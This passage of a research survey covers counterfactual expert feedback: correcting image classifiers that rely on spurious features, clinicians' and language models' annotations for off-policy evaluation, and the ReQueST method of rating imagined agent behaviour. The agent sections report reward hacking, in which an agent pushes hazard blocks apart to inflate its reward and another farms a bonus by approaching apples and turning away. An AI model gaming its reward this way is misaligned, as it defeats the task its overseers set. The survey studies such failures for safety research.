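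Feedback accuracy is one minus the rate at which the model and the labeller disagree on altered pictures. That rate resembles the second disagreement rate in Sen and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem assumes a fixed rule for altering cases, and here the retrained model produces a different set of pictures each time. A high score also depends on the generator. If the generator always enlarged a follicle and added cells at the same time, the labeller would accept every picture, even for a model that used only size.

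### Results on five data sets

The 2025 study measured *average group accuracy*, the mean of a model's accuracy in four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature, so rare groups count as much as common ones. On the follicle data, a model that uses only size would score 50% on this measure and 82% on ordinary accuracy.

In the *Square* set, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background is spurious. The *Smiling* set has photographs of faces with a copyright tag whose visibility is linked to smiling. In the *Blond* set, hair colour is linked to sex. *Camelyon* has tissue images that may contain cancer cells, and the spurious feature is the difference between hospitals. For these four sets, the researchers used 1,000 pictures and set the strength of the spurious link to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

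| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random image variations (DiffAug) | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| More weight on the worst group (GroupDRO) | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Retrained last layer (DFR) | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Spurious direction removed (P-ClArC) | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
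| Spurious direction penalised (RR-ClArC) | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation came first on four of the five datasets, and RR-ClArC beat it on Camelyon. The researchers say it won the four by a wide margin. That fits Square and Smiling, where it led by 15.9 and 10.9 percentage points, but it led by 4.1 points on follicles and by only 1.6 on Blond.

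The researchers say that their method was at a disadvantage because the competing methods were given perfect information about which group each picture belonged to. But in most of the experiments, the labeller was a model trained on a larger data set without the artificial spurious link. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that anyone with such data should just train on it. Each method therefore had help that would often be missing in practice, and the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the procedure and how much from its labeller.

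Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved the model even without any spurious link. The researchers infer that it must have corrected other, unknown spurious features. It may also have passed on some of what the labelling model had learned from its additional data.

The method has a clearer advantage when the spurious link is perfect and the rare groups are empty, as with a bank that has never seen a younger applicant with a high income. DFR and RR-ClArC can't run in this case because they need some pictures from the rare groups. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation can fill those groups with generated pictures, and it still worked on both datasets where the researchers tried this.

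The method helped less when the model had more pretraining. The Camelyon figures above come from a small network trained from scratch, which improved by 23.4 points. UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, gained 2.7 points when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and 4.6 when they trained only a final layer. UNI started higher, but after correction it reached at most 75.2%, less than the corrected small network.

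### When the generator is too weak

To find out how much depends on the generator, the researchers replaced theirs (called SCE) with three older ones:

| Data set | No generator (original model) | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 94.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% |
| Smiling | 51.4% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% |
| Camelyon | 55.3% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

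With the older generators, the model didn't improve on Camelyon, and with two of them it got worse. ACE did almost as well as SCE on Smiling but didn't help on Square. The researchers mention that some generators tend to change features that cover few pixels. This would fit the result, because a copyright tag covers only one corner of a photograph, while the background covers most of a Square picture.

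A generator, much like a text editor, can therefore fail to change some features. If it can't change the background, the expert will never see a picture in which only the background has changed, and the model will keep relying on the background. Testing ACE only on the Smiling pictures would have given no reason to expect this.

### Who gave the labels

People labelled pictures in only one of the 2025 experiments, which used the Square set with a weaker spurious link (0.6) and ran for a single round. It compared four labellers: a model trained on unbiased data, a person, a program with access to the causal feature's location, and a random labeller. The program added up the changes inside and outside the small square and accepted the altered picture if more of the change was inside. The random labeller reduced the model being corrected to chance performance, while the other three improved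 it, and the labeller trained on unbiased data improved it most.

This control shows that bad labels do harm and that adding generated pictures isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing pictures that flip the model's answer, since a random labeller also puts wrong labels into the training data. A better test would add the same number of correctly labelled pictures unrelated to the model's mistakes. The random variations in the main comparison come close to this, and they made no difference on three of the five data sets.

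Seeing whether a small square or its background has become brighter takes no expertise. Judging whether a follicle has gained a layer of cells is harder, but the improvement from 65.9% to 83.9% came from an artificial labeller's labels, not a pathologist's. In 2023, Bender and colleagues had also tried a human labeller on the photographs of faces, with results similar to those of their labelling model, but that task only required recognising blond hair, which most people can do.

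Some of the altered pictures in that study would be hard for anyone to judge. The researchers acknowledge that in one photograph it isn't obvious what the model changed. For the colorectal tissue, the model's accuracy improved, but they leave open whether its new way of deciding makes medical sense. The labeller has only two options. Adding a third button for "can't tell", as Angluin and colleagues' work suggests, would keep guesses out of the training data.

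To save experts' time, Bender and colleagues also had a program arrange the changes on a flat map, with similar ones close together, so that a person could draw a box around a whole group and reject it at once. On the face photographs, this worked about as well as judging pairs one by one. The method depends on the program grouping the changes correctly, because a box that mixes good and bad changes gives some of them the wrong label.

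### Near-miss texts

The model's own rules can also determine which texts to write. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) presents Mocha, a tool for people teaching a classifier their own categories. After a user labels some texts, Mocha derives readable rules from them. One rule assigns restaurant reviews with words like "delicious" or "good" to the category "product". A language model (GPT-4o) then writes texts that match the rule but seem to belong to another category, such as a review about price that calls breakfast "good but overpriced". The user accepts or corrects the suggested label, and Mocha learns new rules.

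These near misses change the right label but not the model's answer, whereas false counterfactuals do the reverse. Both give the labeller a case that the model gets wrong. One participant noticed that the model had learned to associate the word "sister" with fear in a set of tales. After the participant labelled texts that mentioned a sister but expressed other emotions, the model replaced that rule with ones that included "frighten". The correction was only partial, because the new rules also included "stand" and "small".

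Eighteen people used three versions of the tool for 25 minutes each. One version showed ordinary counterexamples, one showed near misses, and one showed near misses with the changed words in black and the rest in grey. Participants labelled an average of 84.6 texts with the highlighting and about 70 with each of the other versions. Near misses without highlighting were no faster to label than ordinary counterexamples, so the speed gain came from the highlighting.

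Adding the labelled counterexamples to the training data improved the model for 16 of the 18 participants. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.52 to 0.72. But the models with counterexamples also had more training data, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't compare them with models given the same number of extra ordinary texts. Huang and colleagues' results with sentence pairs show how much such a comparison can matter.

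Participants' comments also show that labelling altered cases can change how people label. Some changed their labels for the original texts because the near misses had made them reconsider what a category meant. This is useful if the aim is to work out a definition, but it breaks the assumption that the labeller follows a fixed rule. Another participant labelled a text both "sad" and "fearful" after seeing that it matched the model's rule for fear, and said they would probably have chosen only "sad" otherwise. Seeing the model's reasoning can thus bias labellers towards the rules they are supposed to correct.

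### Radiologists who mark regions

A radiologist's existing notes may make it unnecessary to label altered pictures at all. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, use scans on which radiologists have already marked the suspicious area. During training, a program generates an altered scan that flips the model's answer and penalises any change outside the marked area. Write x for the original scan, x* for the altered one and m for a mask that is 1 inside the marked area and 0 elsewhere. The training objective for one scan is

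classification loss + λ Σ |x* − x| (1 − m),

where the sum runs over all pixels and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If flipping the answer requires a total change of 2 inside the area and 5 outside, the penalty is 5λ. The altered scan depends on the model's own parameters, so the program also has to work out how x* would shift if those parameters changed. This makes training expensive.

To test the method, the researchers created a shortcut by putting a plus sign in the corner of every malignant training image and a minus sign in the corner of every benign one. In the test images, they assigned the signs at random. The penalty raised accuracy from 53.5% to 70.1% on lung scans and from 59.2% to 63.3% on breast images. A further version, which first predicts features that radiologists had recorded, such as spiky edges, and bases its diagnosis on those, reached 72.2% on lung scans and 65.6%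 on breast images. A model given only the marked areas scored 78.9% and 72.6%.

The comparison with older methods on lung scans is less impressive than it looks. Two of them scored 65.6% and 34.3%, with almost no variation between runs. These scores add up to nearly 100%, which suggests that one method always gave the more common answer and the other always gave the rarer one. If so, a model that ignores the scan can score 65.6%, only 6.6 points less than the new method.

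Radiologists mark each scan once, and the program can reuse the marks in every round of training, whereas each newly generated picture needs a new label. But a mark only shows where to look. Enlarging a follicle mostly changes pixels in and around it, so a mark that includes the surrounding area would still let a model use size. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this with the recorded features, which describe what matters inside the marked area, but this works only for features that radiologists have written down.

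### A vision-language model as go-between

Marking every image takes a lot of time. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, replaces most of this work with a short description of each class. A program computes which parts of an image support a small vision model's answer and groups them into regions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compares the regions with the description and labels each one as relevant or irrelevant. Further training penalises the small model if its output is sensitive to pixels in the irrelevant regions. The method generates no altered pictures, and the expert's knowledge enters only through the descriptions.

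The program sends the vision-language model only the pictures on which the small model is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than real signs of disease. In a set of knee X-rays, hospital tags appeared on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Of the pictures selected this way, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of a random selection and 2% of the pictures on which the small model was least confident.

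With GPT-4o as the go-between, 87% of its verdicts about irrelevant regions were correct, and accuracy in the worst group of knee images rose by 16 percentage points. With GPT-5, all verdicts were correct and the gain was 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, only 42% were correct, but accuracy still rose by 9 points. Simply balancing the groups in the training data raised accuracy in the worst group even more than using GPT-4o did, but considerably lowered overall accuracy.

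The go-between contributed little medical knowledge in this test. It could distinguish a hospital tag from a knee, but could not identify which part of the knee matters for the diagnosis. On photographs of skin lesions, it rejected nearly everything except the lesion. In a user study, 18 people agreed with its choice of regions in 88% of cases, but they were data scientists familiar with medical images, not doctors.

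Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that relevant and spurious features don't always occupy separate parts of an image, and follicle size is one example. They also note that experts may have learned some patterns by intuition and find them hard to describe. Such an expert might still be able to label altered pictures, because recognising that a follicle has gained a layer of cells doesn't require a written definition.

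## Medicine: clinicians estimate the outcome of treatments not given

A hospital that wants to change how it doses intravenous potassium has records only of patients treated under the old rules. If its doctors rarely gave a high dose, the records contain little about what a high dose does. Experts can help fill this gap, but they have to estimate what would have happened to a patient given a high dose, which is a different task from saying what a model's output should be.

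*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a new policy from records made under an old one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for each kind of patient. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The *value* of a policy is the average reward patients would get under it.

### Reweighting the patients on record

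A standard method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have chosen more often. Let π_b(a|s) be the probability that the old policy gives treatment a to a patient of kind s, let π_e(a|s) be the same probability under the new policy, and let r be the patient's reward. Each patient contributes

(π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)) · r,

and the estimate is the average of these contributions.

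Suppose 100 similar patients could each receive a low or a high dose. The old policy gives the high dose with probability 0.2 and the new one with probability 0.7. Under the old policy, 40 of the 80 low-dose patients recovered, and 16 of the 20 high-dose patients did. Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability of giving the dose they received, divided by the old policy's. This is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a low-dose patient and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for a high-dose patient. The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is (40 × 0.375 + 16 × 3.5)/100 = 0.71.

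One more recovery among the high-dose patients would raise this estimate by 3.5 percentage points. If only 2 of the 100 patients had received the high dose, one more recovery would raise it by 35 points, so the estimate would depend mostly on luck. If nobody had received the high dose and 50 of the 100 low-dose patients had recovered, the estimate would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is 0.56 too low because it counts no recoveries among the 70% of patients who would get the high dose.

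### Why the answers can't simply become new records

Tang and Wiens fill such gaps with counterfactual annotations, which here are clinicians' estimates of the reward if the patient had received a different treatment (for example, a 0.8 chance of recovery). The task is harder when there are several decisions in a row, because the clinician has to estimate the total reward from that point on, assuming that the new policy makes all the later decisions.

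Tang and Wiens show with a two-patient example that adding each answer to the data as if it were another patient can produce errors. One patient recovers on either treatment and the other on neither, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The old policy gave both patients treatment A. A clinician correctly says that the first patient would also have recovered on treatment B, and nobody annotates the second patient.

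The new policy gives B to the first patient and A to the second. With the annotation added as a third record, patients of the first kind seem to receive A and B equally often. The B record therefore has weight 1/0.5 = 2, the first patient's A record has weight 0, and the second patient's record has weight 1 but a reward of 0. The estimate is (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The annotation was right, but adding it as a separate record made patients who recover look twice as common as patients who don't.

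The remedy is to divide each patient's weight between the real outcome and the annotations so that the parts sum to one. If the first patient's real record gets a weight of α and the annotation 1 − α, the patient contributes

α · (0/α) · 1 + (1 − α) · (1/(1 − α)) · 1 = 1.

The second patient contributes 0, and the average is 0.5, which is correct. The denominators have changed because each is now the share of the weight for that kind of patient that falls on a given treatment, counting both real outcomes and annotations.

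### Equal weights

The formula becomes simple if clinicians annotate every treatment that each patient didn't receive, and all K treatments get a weight of 1/K. Whatever the old policy did, each treatment then has a 1/K share of the total weight. The ratio for treatment a is π_e(a|s) divided by 1/K, or K · π_e(a|s). Multiplying by the weight 1/K leaves π_e(a|s), so each patient contributes

π_e(a|s) · r + Σ π_e(ã|s) · g(ã),

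where a is the treatment the patient received, the sum runs over the other treatments ã, and g(ã) is the clinician's estimate for ã.

If a patient recovered on the low dose and the clinician puts their chance of recovery on the high dose at 0.8, the patient contributes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. A patient who didn't recover, with the same estimate for the high dose, contributes 0.56. If half of the low-dose patients recover, the average is 0.71, even if nobody received the high dose.

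The weights no longer depend on the old policy's probabilities, so a rare treatment doesn't produce huge weights. Tang and Wiens prove that the equal-weights estimate never has higher variance than importance sampling if the old policy used every treatment the new one uses, and if the annotations are right on average and vary as much as real outcomes. In the example with 20 high-dose patients, the standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.03.

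### How a clinician's error reaches the estimate

Suppose the old policy never gave the high dose and the clinician overrates it by 0.2 on average. The new policy gives it with probability 0.7, so the estimate is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 too high. If the old policy gave the high dose to 20% of patients, their real outcomes replace the clinician's guess, and with equal weights the error falls to 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112. In general, with equal weights, an annotation error of ε for treatment a adds

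(1 − π_b(a|s)) · π_e(a|s) · ε

to the estimated value for patients of kind s.

An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose 50% of patients recover on the low dose but only 45% on the high dose, which the old policy never used. The new policy's true value is 0.465, below the old policy's 0.5. If a clinician estimates the chance of recovery on the high dose at 65%, the new policy's estimated value rises to 0.605, and the hospital adopts the worse policy.

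Errors in a clinician's estimates largely cancel out if some are too high and others too low. But if the clinician believes the drug works better than it does, annotating more patients won't correct the resulting bias. Colleagues who trained in the same hospital or read the same trials may share that belief.

### Toy problems and simulated sepsis

Tang and Wiens first tested their method on toy problems with two kinds of patient and two treatments. The table gives the bias and standard deviation for two cases. In the first, the old policy never uses treatment B and the new one uses it half the time for one kind of patient. In the second, the old policy uses A and B equally often for those patients and the new one always uses B.

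| Estimate | Old policy never uses B | Old policy uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | −0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1.6 |
| Annotations added as new records | 0.1 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 1.8 |
| Equal weights | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.7 |

The standard deviations are for a single patient's contribution. Averaging over 1,000 patients divides them by about 32 but leaves the bias unchanged. In the second case, the typical error would then be about 0.02 with equal weights, 0.05 with records only, and 0.17 with annotations added as new records. Adding the annotations this way therefore gives a larger error than leaving them out, even though they are correct.

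The larger test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, whose treatment involves a series of decisions. The researchers generated 50 data sets of 1,000 patients each and estimated the values of a range of new policies. They also checked whether the estimates correctly showed which policies were better than the old one.

| Estimate | Typical error | Worse policies judged better | Better policies judged worse |
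|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.113 | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| Annotations added as new records | 0.128 | 11.6% | 78.1% |
| Equal weights, ideal annotations | 0.013 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Equal weights, annotations assume old policy | 0.070 | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| The same after correction | 0.028 | 4.2% | 14.1% |

The ideal annotations assume that the new policy makes all later decisions. Clinicians will find it easier to imagine one unusual treatment followed by normal care, as in the fourth row. These annotations still did better than the records alone, but with them, more than a fifth of the policies that were worse than the old one appeared to be better.

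The correction in the last row uses a rough model, built from the records, of how patients' conditions change. It adjusts the annotation by the calculated difference in outcome between the old and new policies after the treatment in question. This requires records of similar patients who received that treatment. If there are none, Tang and Wiens suggest using the annotation unchanged, so the correction is missing where the hospital depends most on the clinician.

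The estimates stayed accurate even when the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the annotations, although the rewards only ranged from −1 to 1. Real clinicians' errors could reduce accuracy more if they are less random.

A complete set of annotations would also require clinicians to give many estimates. With five possible doses, 1,000 patients and ten decisions per patient, they would have to give 40,000. When some annotations are missing, the weights become uneven and the variance can rise above that of importance sampling. Tang and Wiens replace each missing annotation with the average annotation for the same treatment in similar patients, which improved the results in the simulator even when many annotations were missing.

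Tang and Wiens simulated all the annotations and say experiments with real clinicians are the necessary next step. They recommend the method only for policies that have passed every check on past records. They also note that clinicians needn't see the new policy while annotating, which makes them less likely to favour it. However, the ideal annotations for a series of decisions are based on the assumption that the new policy makes the later decisions, so clinicians must know what it would do.

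### Combining annotations with an outcome model

A hospital can also fit an *outcome model*, which predicts the reward for any patient and treatment. If the model is wrong, real outcomes can correct it. A *doubly robust* estimate does this by adding an importance-weighted correction to the model's prediction. Write m(a) for the predicted reward of treatment a for a given patient. A patient who received treatment a and had reward r contributes

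Σ π_e(ã|s) · m(ã) + (π_e(a|s) / π_b(a|s)) · (r − m(a)),

where the sum now runs over all treatments.

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of adding annotations to this formula. The estimator DM⁺-IS uses them to help train the model (the "direct method", or DM), DM-IS⁺ uses them alongside the real outcomes in the importance-sampling (IS) correction, and DM⁺-IS⁺ does both.

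DM⁺-IS withstands bad annotations because its correction uses only real outcomes. Suppose the old policy gives the high dose to 20% of patients, the new policy gives it to 70%, and bad annotations lead the model to overestimate its outcome by 0.2. This makes the model's part of the estimate 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 too high. In the correction, each high-dose patient's outcome is on average 0.2 below the prediction and has a weight of 3.5, which lowers that patient's contribution by 3.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. Since 20% of patients received the high dose, the correction lowers the estimate by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which cancels the error.

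If the correction uses the annotations, part of their error remains in the estimate. With equal weights and a full set of annotations, the model cancels out of the formula, so DM-IS⁺ and DM⁺-IS⁺ both give exactly the same result as Tang and Wiens's method. The next table shows the bias in the running example, assuming that the clinician overrates only the high dose and that a model trained on the annotations makes the same mistake.

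| Where the annotations enter | Old policy gave high dose to 20% | Old policy never gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Model only (DM⁺-IS) | 0 | 0.14 |
| Correction only (DM-IS⁺) | 0.112 | 0.14 |
| Both (DM⁺-IS⁺) | 0.112 | 0.14 |

When the old policy used every treatment, an ordinary doubly robust estimate without annotations has no bias. Using bad annotations in the correction can therefore make the estimate worse than ignoring them would, and more records won't remove the bias they introduce.

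The last column is less reassuring because the proof that DM⁺-IS is unbiased assumes that the old policy sometimes gave each treatment that the new policy uses. Mandyam and colleagues' opening example, a hospital that has never prescribed a newly developed drug, breaks this assumption, so no real outcomes could correct an overoptimistic annotation there. Their guarantee covers rare treatments, for which annotations can reduce the variance, but not treatments that nobody has received. It also requires knowing how likely the old policy was to give each treatment, which a hospital usually has to estimate.

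In a simulator of a phone app that encourages people to walk, bias in the annotations raised the error of the estimates much more than noise did, though the error of DM⁺-IS hardly changed with either. In a one-decision version of the sepsis simulator, DM⁺-IS with a deliberately poor outcome model did only slightly worse, relative to the range of rewards, than the best available method. That method had a correct outcome model and used annotations only when they were perfect. At least three of the six old policies in this test never used some of the treatments that the new policy uses, but the published averages don't show how DM⁺-IS did in those cases.

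A final test used hospital records of potassium treatment for patients without kidney disease. The new policy was the way doctors treated patients with kidney disease. OpenAI's language model o1 provided 100 annotations. DM⁺-IS had the smallest error and Tang and Wiens's method had the largest, which suggests that the annotations were imperfect.

### Language models as annotators

The follow-up study *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) relied entirely on language models for its annotations. It used records of patients who received potassium or concentrated sodium solution outside intensive care. The language model got a summary of the patient's condition, a paragraph from a medical reference work about which facts matter, and a dose the patient hadn't received. It then predicted what the patient's blood potassium or sodium level would have been three hours after the infusion ended.

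A fixed formula turned each prediction into a reward. The reward is 1 inside the normal range, and at a distance d outside it,

exp(−½ (d / 2.5)²).

This formula is lenient for potassium. If the normal range is 3.5 to 5 mmol/L, as in the earlier study, a dangerously low level of 2.5 still gets a reward of 0.92. A prediction can therefore be medically wrong and still give nearly the right annotation. For sodium, where levels vary more, a value five units outside the range gets a reward of only 0.14.

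The researchers created three pairs of old and new policies by dividing the patients by sex, by a relevant disease, or by dose. Annotations helped more when the two policies overlapped less. Men and women received nearly the same treatment, so the estimates were already accurate and annotations added little. When the records came from low-dose patients and the new policy came from high-dose patients, annotations cut the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

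These percentages measure the distance from the average reward of the patients in the second group, which is used as a substitute for the truth. But doctors probably gave higher doses to patients with lower potassium, and patients with kidney disease clear potassium more slowly, so the first group's outcome under the same policy might have differed from the second group's. A useful control would have been to annotate every missing dose with the same typical reward, which might do fairly well for potassium because the rewards vary little.

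Additional annotations soon stopped helping. The improvement levelled off at about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium. Combining two language models didn't help either, and averaging the annotations of o1 and o3-mini for potassium gave a worse estimate than using o1 alone. To decide when to stop, the researchers suggest measuring how evenly the real and annotated cases cover the doses, using the entropy

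H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of cases with dose a. With four doses, H reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39, when all are equally common. The improvement levelled off when H was close to its maximum. But H depends only on how many annotations each dose has, so it would be the same if every annotation were wrong.

The researchers estimated values with the outcome model alone, without using real outcomes to correct them, because they had to infer both policies from limited data and didn't trust the resulting weights. This is reasonable when the policies barely overlap, but it leaves the estimate with no protection against biased annotations.

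Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead ask how to divide a limited budget among experts and language models that differ in cost, bias and noise. Compared with using no annotations, their method reduced mean squared error by 20.58% on a synthetic clinical problem and by 10.77% on an education problem with annotations from language models. These are reductions of about 11% and 6% in root mean squared error, the measure used for the 83% figure.

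### Checking estimates of outcomes that nobody saw

None of the three medical studies collected estimates from practising clinicians, so we don't know how large or systematic clinicians' errors would be. The obvious test is to hide a real outcome and ask the annotator to predict it. *APRIL* did this with five language models, which predicted whether the potassium or sodium level after the dose actually given was low, normal or high. Their weighted F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium. These scores need a baseline for comparison, because if 90% of the results were normal, always predicting "normal" would score 0.85.

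The scores also poorly predicted which annotations would be most useful. For sodium, o3-mini had the lowest accuracy of the five models in all three divisions of the patients, yet its annotations were one of the two best sets for estimating the policy's value. For potassium, o1's annotations gave the best estimates, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted the recorded levels slightly better.

Even a perfect score on the hidden-outcome test would apply only to doses that doctors chose to give. Doctors give a high dose to patients who seem to need it and avoid it in patients who might not tolerate it. An annotator could predict the outcomes of a high dose well in the first group and badly in the second, and the test would not detect the difference. The test is impossible for a treatment that nobody has received.

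Comparing language models with experts can reveal some systematic errors. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) combines a small number of expert labels with many machine labels, and applies this method to case notes from street outreach to homeless people. Off-the-shelf language models recorded less progress than human experts did, probably because the notes reflect an organisation's internal way of assessing clients. These notes describe events that happened, so an expert can determine what they say by reading them. For a treatment not given, however, the expert's answer is a second estimate, which could agree with the model's because both make the same mistake.

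A hospital can at least calculate how wrong the annotations would have to be to change its decision. In the example where nobody had received the high dose, the old policy had a value of 0.5 and the new one an estimated value of 0.71. An annotation error shifts that estimate by 0.7 times the size of the error, so the new policy is better unless the clinician overrated the high dose by more than 0.21/0.7 = 0.3. If the hospital thinks an error that large is plausible, asking the same clinician about more patients will not help. The hospital would need outcomes from patients who received the high dose, for example in a small, closely monitored trial.

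## Agents: people rate imagined behaviour before the agent acts

Programs that learn by acting can cause harm while they learn, just as even a closely monitored clinical trial exposes some patients to a treatment that may harm them. In *reinforcement learning*, a program (the *agent*) tries actions, receives a reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that earned more. An agent that learns to drive this way has to leave the road many times before it learns to stay on it.

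In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed *ReQueST* ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), a method in which a person rates imagined behaviour. A program predicts the consequences of an action, and the person only judges whether they are good. This is easier than the task of Tang and Wiens's clinicians, who had to predict what a treatment would do, but the person's judgement is of little use if the program's prediction is wrong.

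### From recordings to a working agent

A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations together with the agent's action in each. The method has five steps:

1. Engineers record behaviour in the real environment, such as random movements or careful driving by an expert. From the recordings they train an *environment model* (also called a dynamics model or world model), which predicts the next situation from the current one and an action.
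2. A program strings these predictions together into imagined trajectories and picks the ones on which a label would be most informative.
3. A person watches each trajectory and labels its moments as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. A *reward model* learns to predict the labels. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until it can recognise both rewards and unsafe states, the condition that DeepMind (2019) gives for letting the agent start.
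5. The agent acts. It simulates many sequences of actions in the environment model, adds up the predicted rewards, carries out the beginning of the best sequence and then plans again.

### Four ways to choose a trajectory

Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) scores how informative a label on τ would be and p(τ) is the probability of τ under the environment model. If λ is too small, the search can end in impossible scenes that nobody can read, like the blurs between a 5 and a 7. If λ is too large, the person sees only ordinary behaviour.

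The four versions of J favour, respectively, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward models, and distance from the trajectories that already have labels. Suppose a robot has to cross a garden to its charging station, and the person has so far labelled only trips on or near the paved path. For simplicity, each trip gets a single rating between −1 and 1, and there are two reward models.

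| Imagined trip | Reward model A | Reward model B | Distance from nearest labelled trip | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the pond | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 m | −1 |
| Through the long grass | −0.8 | −0.9 | 3 m | 1 |
| Over the flower bed | 0.6 | −0.5 | 2 m | −1 |
| Behind the shed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9 m | −1 |

A search for high predicted reward picks the pond, because both reward models treat still water like paving. The agent also plans by looking for the highest predicted reward, so it would have driven into the pond. This search finds the errors that an agent would exploit. A search for low predicted reward picks the long grass, which is harmless. Such errors don't damage the robot, but they can stop it from doing its job.

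The reward models disagree most about the flower bed, so the existing labels must be compatible with either answer. They nearly agree about the area behind the shed, but only because they extrapolate in the same way from trips elsewhere. The trip behind the shed is selected for its novelty, since it would never be selected for disagreement, and the person sees that it ends at the cellar steps. With these four labels added, the robot goes through the long grass.

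### Tests with simulated and human raters

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a two-dimensional navigation task and an image-based car-racing game, with labels supplied by a program that knew the true rewards. The reward models transferred to new starting positions better than those from earlier methods, and the imagined trajectories exposed overly high reward predictions before the agent acted. But the simulated labels had none of the errors a person might make when judging a blurred scene. The environment models were also trained on data from random exploration, which can itself be unsafe.

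In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people do both the exploring and the rating. Their agent has to eat three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena the agent can fall off the edge, and in the other it must not touch two red blocks. An ordinary learning agent's reward in this second version depends on the distance between the blocks, so the agent can get a high reward by pushing them apart.

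Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere but avoid the hazard, and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. One contractor then rated imagined clips by drawing a curve with the mouse, high near an apple and at the minimum near an edge or a block. This contractor spent ten hours drawing 500 curves for random behaviour and 200 for trajectories with very high or very low predicted reward. The experiment didn't use disagreement or novelty to choose clips.

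In the arena with the edge, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and the resulting agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. In the arena with the blocks, the ordinary agent mostly tampered with its reward. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

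Every training accident in the ReQueST count was a contractor's mistake during exploration, so Rahtz and colleagues argue that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. But both the count and that estimate leave out any accidents during tuning. The researchers chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the arena itself, because the model's error on held-out ratings correlated poorly with the agent's performance. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real-world task. They also tuned the ordinary agent through trial runs, so comparing it with ReQueST may still be fair.

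### Where the imagined scenes misled

Apples appeared and disappeared as the imagined agent moved, and long trajectories sometimes became a jumble of colours. If no red block was visible at the start of an episode, the environment model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it could see the blocks.

The contractor's instructions covered some of these flaws. The contractor had to rate a video 0 if it was too blurred to follow, the same rating as for looking at a wall. If a dangerous scene became too blurred to follow before the hazard was visible, a contractor who followed the instructions would have rated it as harmless.

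The reward model's predictions flickered along with the apples. In one episode, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. The researchers replayed the plans the agent had simulated and rejected. One of them led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

The engineers caused another failure by adding a bonus to make the agent eat apples and not just stand beside them. The agent received 100 when the predicted reward rose to 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 within 15 steps. It sometimes collected this bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high predicted reward apparently used the reward model without the bonus, so it could not have exposed this behaviour. A search has to use the same objective as the agent, including any bonuses, to find the errors the agent will exploit.

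Performance stopped improving after about 250 curves, so more ratings would have helped little. The environment model was the bigger limit because it didn't stay coherent over a whole episode or match the arena closely enough for the researchers to test the finished agent in it before deployment.

### People who drive inside the environment model

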